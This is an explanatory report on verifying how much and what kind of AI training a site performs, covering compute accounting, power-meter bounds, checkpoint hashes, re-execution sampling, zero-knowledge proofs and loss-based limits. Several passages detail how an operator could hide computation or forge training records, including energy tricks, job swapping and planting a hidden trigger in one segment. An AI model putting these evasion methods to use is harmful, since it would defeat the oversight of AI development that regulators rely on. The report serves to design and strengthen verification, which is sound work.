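The simplest way to estimate a run's total FLOP is to rearrange the formula for run length. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that cloud providers could calculate this total for each large customer and report it twice a year. A provider that cannot measure the share of peak speed its chips achieve would assume a standard value or infer the share from power use. The result depends heavily on that share. In 30 days, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second do 1.0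 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of their peak and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%. The difference is more than twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figures also come from the provider's own logs and bills, which it could falsify.

Compute accounting is a stricter method. The verifier checks each declared job, for example by re-execution, then adds up the compute the jobs used and compares the total with the most the chips could have performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. If a site could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month and the verifier has confirmed jobs that used 9.5 × 10^25, the remaining 5 × 10^24 is too little for a 10^25 FLOP training run that month.

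The total amount of computing is hard to verify because chips often do more operations than a job requires. During training, they may repeat some calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier accepts the extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP as repetition, a dishonest operator can avoid repeating calculations and use that computing for something else. If the verifier doesn't accept it, an honest operator cannot account for a third of its computing.

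Baker and colleagues favour a strict estimate that assumes the operator uses its chips very efficiently, leaving no spare computing power to hide. To keep honest operators from failing the test, the verifier could base the estimate on a level of efficiency that is achievable in practice and help them reach it, perhaps with compensation.

They also describe a trick that works even when every declared job is genuine. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first server did A and the second did B, which accounts for 100 units of each. In fact it swapped the jobs and did 200 units of each. Both servers were busy for the whole hour, but half of their work is hidden. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the operator to assign each job to the server that does it best.

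Counting the hours chips are in use is easier than counting operations. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this with a sealed electricity meter on each server's power supply. They would add cameras to deter tampering, and inspections to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. One meter for the whole site would be cheaper but less accurate, because the verifier would have to subtract the energy that cooling and other equipment use.

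A verifier can also leave some chips' operations out of the total if it trusts that the connections between them are too slow for training a large model. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of about 128 chips and limiting the connections between groups. They calculate that groups training Llama 3.1-405B would each have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second, while inference needs about 85 kilobytes a second. Training methods designed for slow connections might cut the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes a second, but their illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still be about 100 times too slow. The limit would not stop the chips from generating the attempts that a model learns from in RL, though, because that is inference.

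### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

A power meter could help here because every operation uses energy, whether or not it appears in the operator's records. But the verifier can't simply divide the total energy by a fixed amount per operation to count the operations, because the energy used per operation varies widely, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*.

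Measurements on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, found that the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers. One joule can therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The number format accounts for most of the difference, a factor of about 13.5. The values of the numbers account for a factor of almost two, because transistors use energy when they switch and multiplying by zero switches few of them. The operator chooses both the format and the values, and a meter outside the chip can't detect either.

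An operator can use this uncertainty to hide work. Suppose it declares 100 operations on 16-bit numbers, and the verifier confirms the format. On the A100, each of those operations can take anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the verifier has to accept a total of up to 219. If the operator arranges the declared work so that it takes only 110, it can use the other 109 picojoules for 214 hidden operations on 8-bit zeros, which take an extra 0.51 each, and the total will still be within the range the verifier accepts.

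Kimpson, Baker and Graham express the result as a number called beta (β). It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, divided by the most the machine could have done in the same time using the declared number format. If energy were the only limit, beta would be:

β = h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + E ÷ (r₃ × C)

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
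- r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation.
- r₃ is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation.
- E is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except computing, such as leakage and cooling.
- C is the machine's capacity, meaning the most operations it could do in that time in the declared format.

The first part of the formula covers the trick with the 100 operations. It grows with h, because more declared work gives the operator more energy to save. The second part covers energy the operator can save elsewhere, for example by keeping the chip cooler than the verifier has to allow for.

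Hidden work also needs time on the machine. If declared work takes up 90% of the time, only 10% is left, however much energy the operator has saved. An A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the time limit is 2 × (1 − h), where h is the share of capacity used by declared work. The true limit is the smaller of the time and energy limits. An operator can hide nothing on a machine that is fully busy with declared work, and little on one that does very little declared work. The worst case is in between, when declared work takes 42% of capacity and both limits equal 1.16. Beta can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are faster than the declared ones.

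### How large the hidden work could be

The figure of 1.16 is based on the assumption that the operator can minimize energy use in every respect at once, which a real chip may not allow. The calculation also counts hidden operations as using only as much energy as operations on zeros, which would compute nothing useful. To see what was achievable in practice, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran pairs of ten-second tests on an A100. In each pair, the honest run did the declared work on numbers that took a lot of energy to process, while the dishonest run did the same amount of declared work on numbers that took less and used the energy saved for hidden operations. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for such a meter on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

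If the verifier could assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, the upper figure would fall to 0.66. The argument for this assumption is that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. This argument is stronger for the A100 than for newer chips such as the H100, which can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

More access narrows the range much further. The table shows what this means for a compute threshold, using the example of a site that could do at most 10^26 FLOP in a month, about the peak capacity of 39,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Each row adds to what the verifier knows in the row above.

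| What the verifier knows | Beta | Possible hidden work in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The energy the declared work really needs, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| That hidden operations take at least as much energy as those of a measured language model | 0.071 | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
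| That the chips were in use the whole time and never cold | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

A verifier who has only the meter and the number format cannot rule out a hidden run above either the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP or the European threshold of 10^25. The hidden load of 0.41 achieved in the experiment corresponds to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the European threshold. If the verifier uses everything in the table, the most work that could be hidden is below both thresholds.

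Hidden work accumulates, so at 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP a month an operator would reach the lower threshold of 10^25 in about 51 days, and 10^26 in about 17 months. Watching for longer does not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the operator's choices and not from random errors in the meter. A larger site could also hide more. The imagined site's 100,000 H100s could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month with 16-bit numbers, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10^25, one and a half times the lower threshold.

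The bottom rows of the table are also not achievable yet. To benefit from re-execution, the verifier has to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, since a chip that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage and less energy per operation. The chip could report its clock speed through a tamper-proof channel, the site could lock it, or an antenna might detect it from outside, but no verifier can use any of these methods today. Without one of them, beta stays at about 1 even with re-execution.

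The figure of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's and operator's chips using nearly the same energy for the same work. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2% or 3%, but a different make of chip could raise beta to about 0.54. The third row depends on the hidden work resembling one of two language-model workloads that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured, and they do not claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

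All the figures assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. An operator that skipped the work could use all of that work's energy for something else. Re-execution is therefore necessary even if the verifier needs only a rough estimate of the total.

Scaling beta from one chip to a site is also an assumption. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured single A100s with the chip's own energy counter, and they give no formula for many chips. At a real site, the operator could divide the declared work unevenly so that each chip hid as much as possible. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, which add to the uncertainty. The FLOP figures for whole sites therefore only illustrate scale, and the real numbers could be higher.

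### Why the kind is easier than the amount

The two tests use the same electricity measurements differently. An estimate of the amount of computation reduces them to one total, which the verifier can convert into operations only if it knows the energy per operation. The signature check compares 25 properties of the current's pattern and ignores the current's strength. An operator can lower the energy per operation by choosing numbers that take less energy to process, but training still has to update the parameters, and those updates leave a pattern that inference does not produce.

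The first test, the signature check, is also more likely to catch a hidden run the longer the run lasts. The run has to evade the check in every window for weeks, so even a modest detection rate can be enough, unless the disguise works every time. By contrast, a small error in measuring the amount of computation lets the operator hide the same share of the machine's capacity every day, so the hidden total keeps growing.

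The signature check might also improve the estimate of how much was computed. If it showed that the chips ran only a few known workloads, the verifier could rule out hidden operations that use very few resources and use a higher value for r₃, which reduces beta from 0.34 to 0.071 in the table. Nobody has tested the combination, and the check would first have to work on larger models and on many chips at once.

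Rules about the kind of work are therefore easier to enforce than limits on its amount. An agreement could reserve some sites for inference and treat any training there as a violation, so the verifier would not need to count FLOP there. However, Baker and colleagues caution that distinguishing training from inference is too crude for most of the rules they consider, partly because developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. A site that ran only inference could spend months generating training data for a model elsewhere, and the signature check would not flag it.

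## What can saved checkpoints prove about the history of a run?

A power meter cannot show that the declared work took place, so to confirm a declaration, a verifier has to re-run some of the work. It needs the model's state at the start and end of a stretch of training, along with the data and code the operator used in between. Operators already save the model's state in checkpoints in case hardware fails, and the verifier can ask for these files, but the operator could have fabricated them.

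### Fixing a record in advance

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to find a second file that matches it. An operator can therefore give the verifier a checkpoint's hash on day 10, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keep the checkpoint itself secret. If the operator hands over the checkpoint on day 40 at the verifier's request, the verifier can recalculate the hash to see whether anything has changed.

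One hash can cover thousands of checkpoints. The operator hashes each checkpoint, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the Merkle root, remains. The verifier can later check any one checkpoint against the root without seeing the others.

A commitment made during the run is much stronger evidence than records produced afterwards. An operator that already knows the final model can spend months fabricating a harmless history that ends there, but during the run it has to commit to the day 10 checkpoint before it knows what the day 11 checkpoint will be. Shavit suggests that the operator also commit to its data and settings before the first update, when it cannot yet know which parameters will result. It is not obvious how to do this for RL, where the model produces much of its training data during the run.

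A commitment proves only that a file has not changed, so an operator can commit to a false checkpoint as easily as to a true one.

### From a chip's memory to a training record

Shavit's design ties the record to physical chips. In a large run, each chip holds some of the model's weights, which change with every update. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip would pause the chip's work, copy the weights to the operator's storage, and log their hash where the operator cannot alter it. The timing is random because an operator who could predict it could swap in false weights just beforehand.

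The operator also keeps a training transcript of the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints. The operator has to match every logged hash to a transcript. The verifier then picks segments of the transcript, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Inspectors also visit a random sample of chips to read the logs and look for tampering.

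| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chip logs a hash | The chip held these weights at some point | How the weights came about |
| The operator supplies a transcript | The operator has committed to one account | Whether the account is true |
| The verifier re-runs segments | The recorded data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next | The segments it did not re-run |
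| Inspectors examine chips | The sampled chips exist and their logs are intact | Chips that do not log or that nobody knows about |

Inspectors have to examine more chips to catch a smaller run, because it leaves traces on fewer of them. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. By Shavit's formula, inspectors need to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 770 to catch one of 10^25 FLOP, and 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3's. The number of inspections therefore grows as strong models need less compute.

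A run that fills the whole site is far easier to find. After ten days, 63% of the chips would have logged their weights at least once, so a sample of three chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Operators could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. But developers often update existing models, so a practical version of this rule would have to let a transcript start from an earlier model and require that model's transcript too.

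In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that on-chip logging was one to five years away. It would not cover chips already sold without the necessary security features, unless someone found a way to retrofit them.

### Forged records

The re-running step comes from work on disputes over model ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, so that they could later prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. Checking the record was supposed to take less computation than training. Researchers later found ways to forge records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

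The problem is harder in arms control because an operator hiding a violation has the true history and can edit it, while a thief has to invent a history for someone else's model. Shavit also assumes that a determined operator might spend more on a forgery than on the run itself.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifted the focus from verifying who trained a model to verifying which data it was trained on. In one of the paper's methods, the operator commits in advance to the random seed for training. Another relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen, so a checkpoint contains faint evidence of its most recent training data. Together, the methods caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning.

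However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the memory test does not reliably detect extra data. If the operator trains on everything it declared and then adds undeclared data, the declared data still leave the expected traces.

Liu and Sharma's own system records every update by signing a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, together with hashes of the data. It also re-runs a random 1% of the updates as training proceeds. An operator that falsified 300 updates would have a 95% chance of being caught, even in a run of a million updates. But the re-runs happen on the operator's own machines, under the control of a deliberately scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the operator cannot copy or alter. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but a state's security service would have much more time and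 skill to reverse-engineer the program.

### How many segments to re-run

Re-running a whole transcript would take as much computing as the original run, so the verifier takes a sample. If a share q of the segments is false and the verifier picks k at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If 5% of segments are false and 60 are picked at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If the run has 1,000 segments, the check uses about 6% of the run's compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips 17 days if each ran at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

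The formula does not contain the total number of segments, so less of the run has to be repeated for the check if the operator saves checkpoints more often. With 10,000 segments, the same 60 picks amount to 0.6% of the run and take less than two days to re-run. But more checkpoints need more storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Ten thousand copies would fill 8,100 terabytes, and a re-run also needs other parts of the training state.

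*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on small networks with at most 500,000 parameters. The simulated cheat stopped training early and submitted its last genuine checkpoint repeatedly in place of the missing part. The verifier re-ran ten segments of each run. When 30% of the run was missing, at most 3% of cheats should have passed under the formula, and 2% to 4% did. When 10% was missing, the limit was 35%, and 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of network.

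In the worst group, 22 of 45 cheats passed. In 21 of them, the verifier had not drawn a false segment. In the other, it drew the segment in which training had stopped, but the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine and the result was close enough to pass.

Sampling is good at finding violations that run through much of the training, such as training on the wrong kind of data, but poor at finding a single event. If an operator used one segment out of 1,000 to plant a hidden trigger in the model, a sample of 60 would include that segment only 6% of the time. The verifier would have to re-run 950 segments for a 95% chance of including it.

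Each segment also has to start where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at the finished model. Otherwise the operator could submit genuine segments from one run with a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol does not yet include this check, which would need only the hashes.

Verifiers could do even less work by skipping the re-runs and checking figures the operator reports, such as the loss at every step. Nguyen and colleagues tested three statistical detectors on this task. Their forger filled the gaps in its record with figures from its own genuine training, plus a little noise. Given one forged run and one honest run, the detectors rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plausible loss curve is therefore very weak evidence that the reported training took place.

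### When honest results differ

A re-run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the chip and its software. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheat can try to keep any discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the re-run's final weights and the claimed checkpoint, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. A segment that the operator never computed scores 1. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest re-runs, or at a small minimum if that is higher. For their image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and at 0.84 a segment could be mostly wrong and still pass. The verifier also rejected 3% of the honest runs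 of that classifier.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter, instead of relying on the final weights. It bases its limits for acceptable differences on how much gradients varied between honest runs on ten GPUs. With the same limits applied to other data and other chips, the check rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% at worst.

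They then simulated an operator that pushes each update as far towards a wrong answer of its choice as the tolerance allows. They tested the attack on a four-billion-parameter language model. When the check measured the distance between final weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack never worked with one-step segments, but it worked 13% of the time with 100-step segments and every time with 2,000-step segments. It failed against the gradient check at every length they tried. In a separate trial without either check, the manipulated model's accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed, so testing the finished model would probably not have revealed the attack.

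Longer segments take less storage because they require fewer checkpoints. In Su and colleagues' example of a million training steps, increasing the segment length from one step to 2,000 cuts storage from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

| | Tested on | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Networks with up to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of training, mostly for a reference run | Wide tolerance for some networks |
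| Su and colleagues | Models with up to 4 billion parameters, only partly retrained | 14% when a committee re-runs 5% of segments | The operator's data are not protected |
| Liu and Sharma | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Trust in a program on the operator's machine |

The largest model trained in full in these tests is about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1-405B, and none of the tests included RL. Su and colleagues also rely partly on a deposit, which the company doing the training pays and then loses if the committee finds a false segment. The deposit is about $490 in one of their examples. This penalty suits a contract with a cloud provider, but it would not deter a government.

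Another approach removes the differences by forcing the chips to do everything in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Fixing the order is harder for the largest models because, with one common way of dividing a model among chips, the available software loses 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between the chips.

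### Proofs without re-running

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince the verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The operator's computers produce the proof as a file that the verifier can often check in less than a second, and the weights and data never leave the site.

Producing the proof is the hard part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and builds each step on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds to prove one iteration for a network of ten million parameters. At that rate, proving a million iterations would take 28 years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a rival system, zkDL, proves an update in under a second for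 another network of that size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves each step for a language model in 17 to 31 seconds, but only by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model fixed.

None of this is close to the scale of a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. A 29-day run would then take about 40,000 years on the same chips.

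Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think sampling can bring this down to between 2% and 10% of the training cost. In their design, the operator commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's structure before the run. At every step, it also commits to hashes of the intermediate results. A device on the network cables between servers records hashes of the traffic, so that the operator cannot invent a run. The auditor then picks a step and a random sample of the numbers computed in it. The operator recalculates the step but only has to prove that the sampled numbers are right. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 will almost certainly include at least one of them.

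They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in training for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, although zkDL has proved updates for a larger network in simplified arithmetic that differs from what the chips compute. The design also leaves out RL, training across several sites, and models that use only some of their parameters for each word. These omissions are serious because an operator could move work into whatever the proof does not cover.

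Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a checkpoint's loss instead of its history. The operator commits to a checkpoint, the verifier then chooses some text, and the operator proves what loss the model achieves on it. The team estimates that a proof on 512 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A verifier could use this to confirm a reported loss without seeing the model, but would not learn what data or how much compute produced the model.

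### Keeping the operator's secrets

Until such proofs are practical, someone has to load the operator's real weights, code and data to re-run a segment. Few operators would give these to a regulator, and none would give them to a rival state.

Shavit proposes a small data centre that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The operator brings the files to it, and the verifier brings the hashes. Chips there check that the files match the hashes, re-run the chosen segments, output only whether the operator passed, and keep nothing afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think this could verify almost every property of a run, including the structure of the model and the data. The facility could also test what a checkpoint can do.

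The building would have to be fairly large. Re-running 6% of a 100,000-chip run as fast as the run proceeds would take 6,000 chips of the same speed, preferably of the same type to keep numerical differences small. With ten times as many checkpoints, 600 chips would be enough. Each side would also have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the building or the chips, because a spy would want the files inside.

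Nobody has shown that such a facility would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues say that one still has to be built, along with tests that can recognise data and code designed to defeat partial re-execution.

### Checking while the run continues

Most of these checks were designed to audit a run after it ends. In Su and colleagues' protocol, the operator commits to its record only after training ends, and Shavit's inspection figures are for catching a run within 30 days of its end. An audit can establish that the operator broke a rule and justify a penalty, but by then the model exists. To get a warning, the verifier has to check segments of the run as the operator completes them.

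Suppose the earlier run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is divided into 1,000 segments of about 42 minutes. The operator sends the hashes at the end of each segment, and the verifier then selects that segment for re-running with a probability of 6%. If the operator keeps to its declaration for ten days and then switches to forbidden data, the verifier has a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the next 49 segments, which span 34 hours. A trusted facility with 6,000 chips needs about 12 hours to re-run a segment. If the files arrive promptly and there is no queue, the verifier knows about the switch by day 12, with 17 days of the run left. If the same facility started only after the run ended, it would need another 29 days to re-run 60 segments.

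The verifier must not fix the number of checks in advance and reveal them one by one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the operator would then know, after the last check has passed, that it could falsify the rest of the run without risk. If every segment has the same independent chance of selection, the operator never knows during the run that the checks are over.

Shavit's chip inspections can also give a warning if inspectors visit throughout the run and look for runs well below the forbidden size. That requires more inspections, since smaller runs are harder to find.

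### Runs that left no record

An operator could pass all of these checks and still be training a second model. Suppose it uses 80,000 of its 100,000 chips for a declared run and says the other 20,000 serve customers. The declared run's transcript is genuine, and every re-run segment matches. But the other 20,000 chips could complete a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days.

Checkpoints are therefore mainly useful for checking declared work. The logs in Shavit's design can also expose an undeclared run, because the run's weights would match no transcript, but this works only if the run used chips that keep logs. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, such as those used for other scientific computing or small-scale research. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

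For the rest, the verifier has to rely on compute accounting and power measurements. A confirmed record of the declared run makes both more useful, but neither covers a site the verifier has never found.

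## Can checkpoints show how capable the model will be before training ends?

A verifier that has confirmed a checkpoint's history knows which data and code produced the model, but not whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network now, or will be able to when training ends two months later.

The verifier can use the checkpoint to estimate the finished model's abilities in two ways. The first is to measure the pretraining loss by having the model predict text it has not trained on. This is quick, works at any point in pretraining, and gives a number that changes in a regular way. The second is to test the model on tasks such as finding flaws in software. These tests give more direct evidence of danger, but a half-trained model may fail tasks that the finished model will do easily.

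### Forecasting the loss

During pretraining, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the curve is usually smooth enough to extend. A common formula for it is:

loss = E + B ÷ x^β

Here x is the share of the run completed, E is the floor that the loss approaches, B is how far above that floor the loss will be when the run ends, and β sets how quickly the loss falls.

Suppose the verifier measures a loss of 1.999 after 10% of a run, 1.905 after 20% and 1.829 after 40%. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.094, and the second lowered it by 0.076, 81% as much. If the pattern holds, the next doubling will lower it by 0.062, to 1.767 after 80% of the run, and the run will end at about 1.75. In a 29-day run, the verifier could make this forecast on day 12, with 17 days left.

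If a rule forbade any loss below 1.78, the verifier could also predict that the run would reach the limit on day 20. This date is less certain than the loss, because the curve is nearly flat by then. An error of only 0.01 in the predicted loss would shift the date by two or three days in either direction.

Developers use the same regularity to plan large runs. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and predict the loss of a larger model before training it. These forecasts can be accurate even for a model trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

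A verifier would also need to know the operator's plans for the rest of the run. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually make each update smaller (learning-rate decay), and the loss then falls faster than the earlier curve would suggest. They may also switch to better text. An honest operator could declare both changes in advance.

The choice of test text also matters, because a model predicts text unusually well if it has trained on that text. If the verifier chose the text only after the operator had committed to a checkpoint, as in Liang and colleagues' method for proving a loss, the operator could not prepare the checkpoint for it.

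### A smooth curve can hide a jump in ability

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) points out that predicting text well is different from completing a task. Raschka still finds it fascinating how closely the measure of text prediction follows people's impressions of how good the models are.

A model's loss and its success rate on a task can change at very different rates, even in a simple case. Suppose a task, such as writing a short computer program, requires 50 correct pieces of text in a row. If the average loss on those pieces is L, the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−50L).

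| Loss on the task's text | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.08 | 1.8% |
| 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 37% |

The loss falls by the same amount at each step, but the first step adds about one percentage point to the chance of success and the last adds 23 points. A verifier that tested at a loss of 0.06 might conclude that the model was nearly useless at a task it would soon do quite well.

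A verifier could forecast a jump in hacking ability if it knew the model's loss specifically on text about hacking. Usually it has only the average loss over many kinds of text. If 1% of the test text is about hacking, the loss on that part could fall by 0.5 while the average fell by only 0.005.

Multiple-choice tests add another complication, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 28%. Later in the run, these rise to 35% and 36%. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, but it now picks the wrong one.

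Forecasts of test scores are therefore less reliable than forecasts of loss, but some are accurate. Researchers have used much smaller models to predict how models of up to 13 billion parameters would score on eight tests. Their predictions were within two percentage points on four of the tests, but missed by about seven points on average on the other four, where scores also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints.

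Performance on longer tasks is harder to predict, and it matters most for safety. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used past data to compare six ways of forecasting AI agents' capabilities. Some predict test scores directly from figures such as a model's compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human judgements, and convert it into a score for a given test. These methods suit forecasts for the whole industry better than forecasts for one run, because two models with the same compute and release date would get the same prediction even if their checkpoints were very different.

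### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to decide when to slow down. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

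Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so loss can give a warning even about abilities that nobody has thought to test. According to 凤凰网, he also favors loss because one number covers a broad range of abilities, models do not max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before RL begins. The early measurement makes the proposal attractive to a verifier, because a model that crossed a limit could be held back before it learns to act on its own.

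Loss can also reveal strong models that a compute threshold misses. Better algorithms let developers train such models with less compute, but the models still have a low loss. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan, who disagrees with Pachocki about much else, also thinks loss now reflects a model's abilities far better than total training compute does.

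Pachocki has four reservations about his own idea. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list them in their assessment for the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop:

- Companies' loss figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure is detached from the tests that would tell a company what to do.
- Loss does not account for advances outside pretraining.
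- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both. Supporters of the proposal replied that such an adjustment would be easy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies.

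Knowing where to set the limit is harder. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. A verifier that stopped a run at 0.70 would be acting on an extrapolation and could not name the danger.

### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the 13 published loss figures. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased November model.

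According to 凤凰网, that unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, compared with about one and a half years at the old rate. It would reach 0.68 after about four months, compared with almost two and a half years. A verifier that had planned its inspections around the 2025 trend would have had a few months to prepare instead of the expected year or more.

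The size of the acceleration is uncertain. 凤凰网 gives a range of four to ten times from METR's analysis, and the newer trend is based on less than a year of models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the early part of the curve and the comparison between the two rates, but it would not explain the steep fall among 2026 models.

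According to 凤凰网, METR also found that the growth in OpenAI's scores on a broad index of abilities had not sped up as much. So a verifier that sees an unusually large drop in loss can't assume that the model's abilities have grown in proportion.

Forecasting the next model's capability is different from forecasting within a single run, as in the 29-day run. Within a run, the method and the model stay much the same, and the verifier extends a curve it has already observed. The next model may use a new method, and the old curve would not show that.

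### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. His main objection is that loss misses what a model learns in RL. To show this, he compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. These are the figures as 凤凰网 reports them:

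| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

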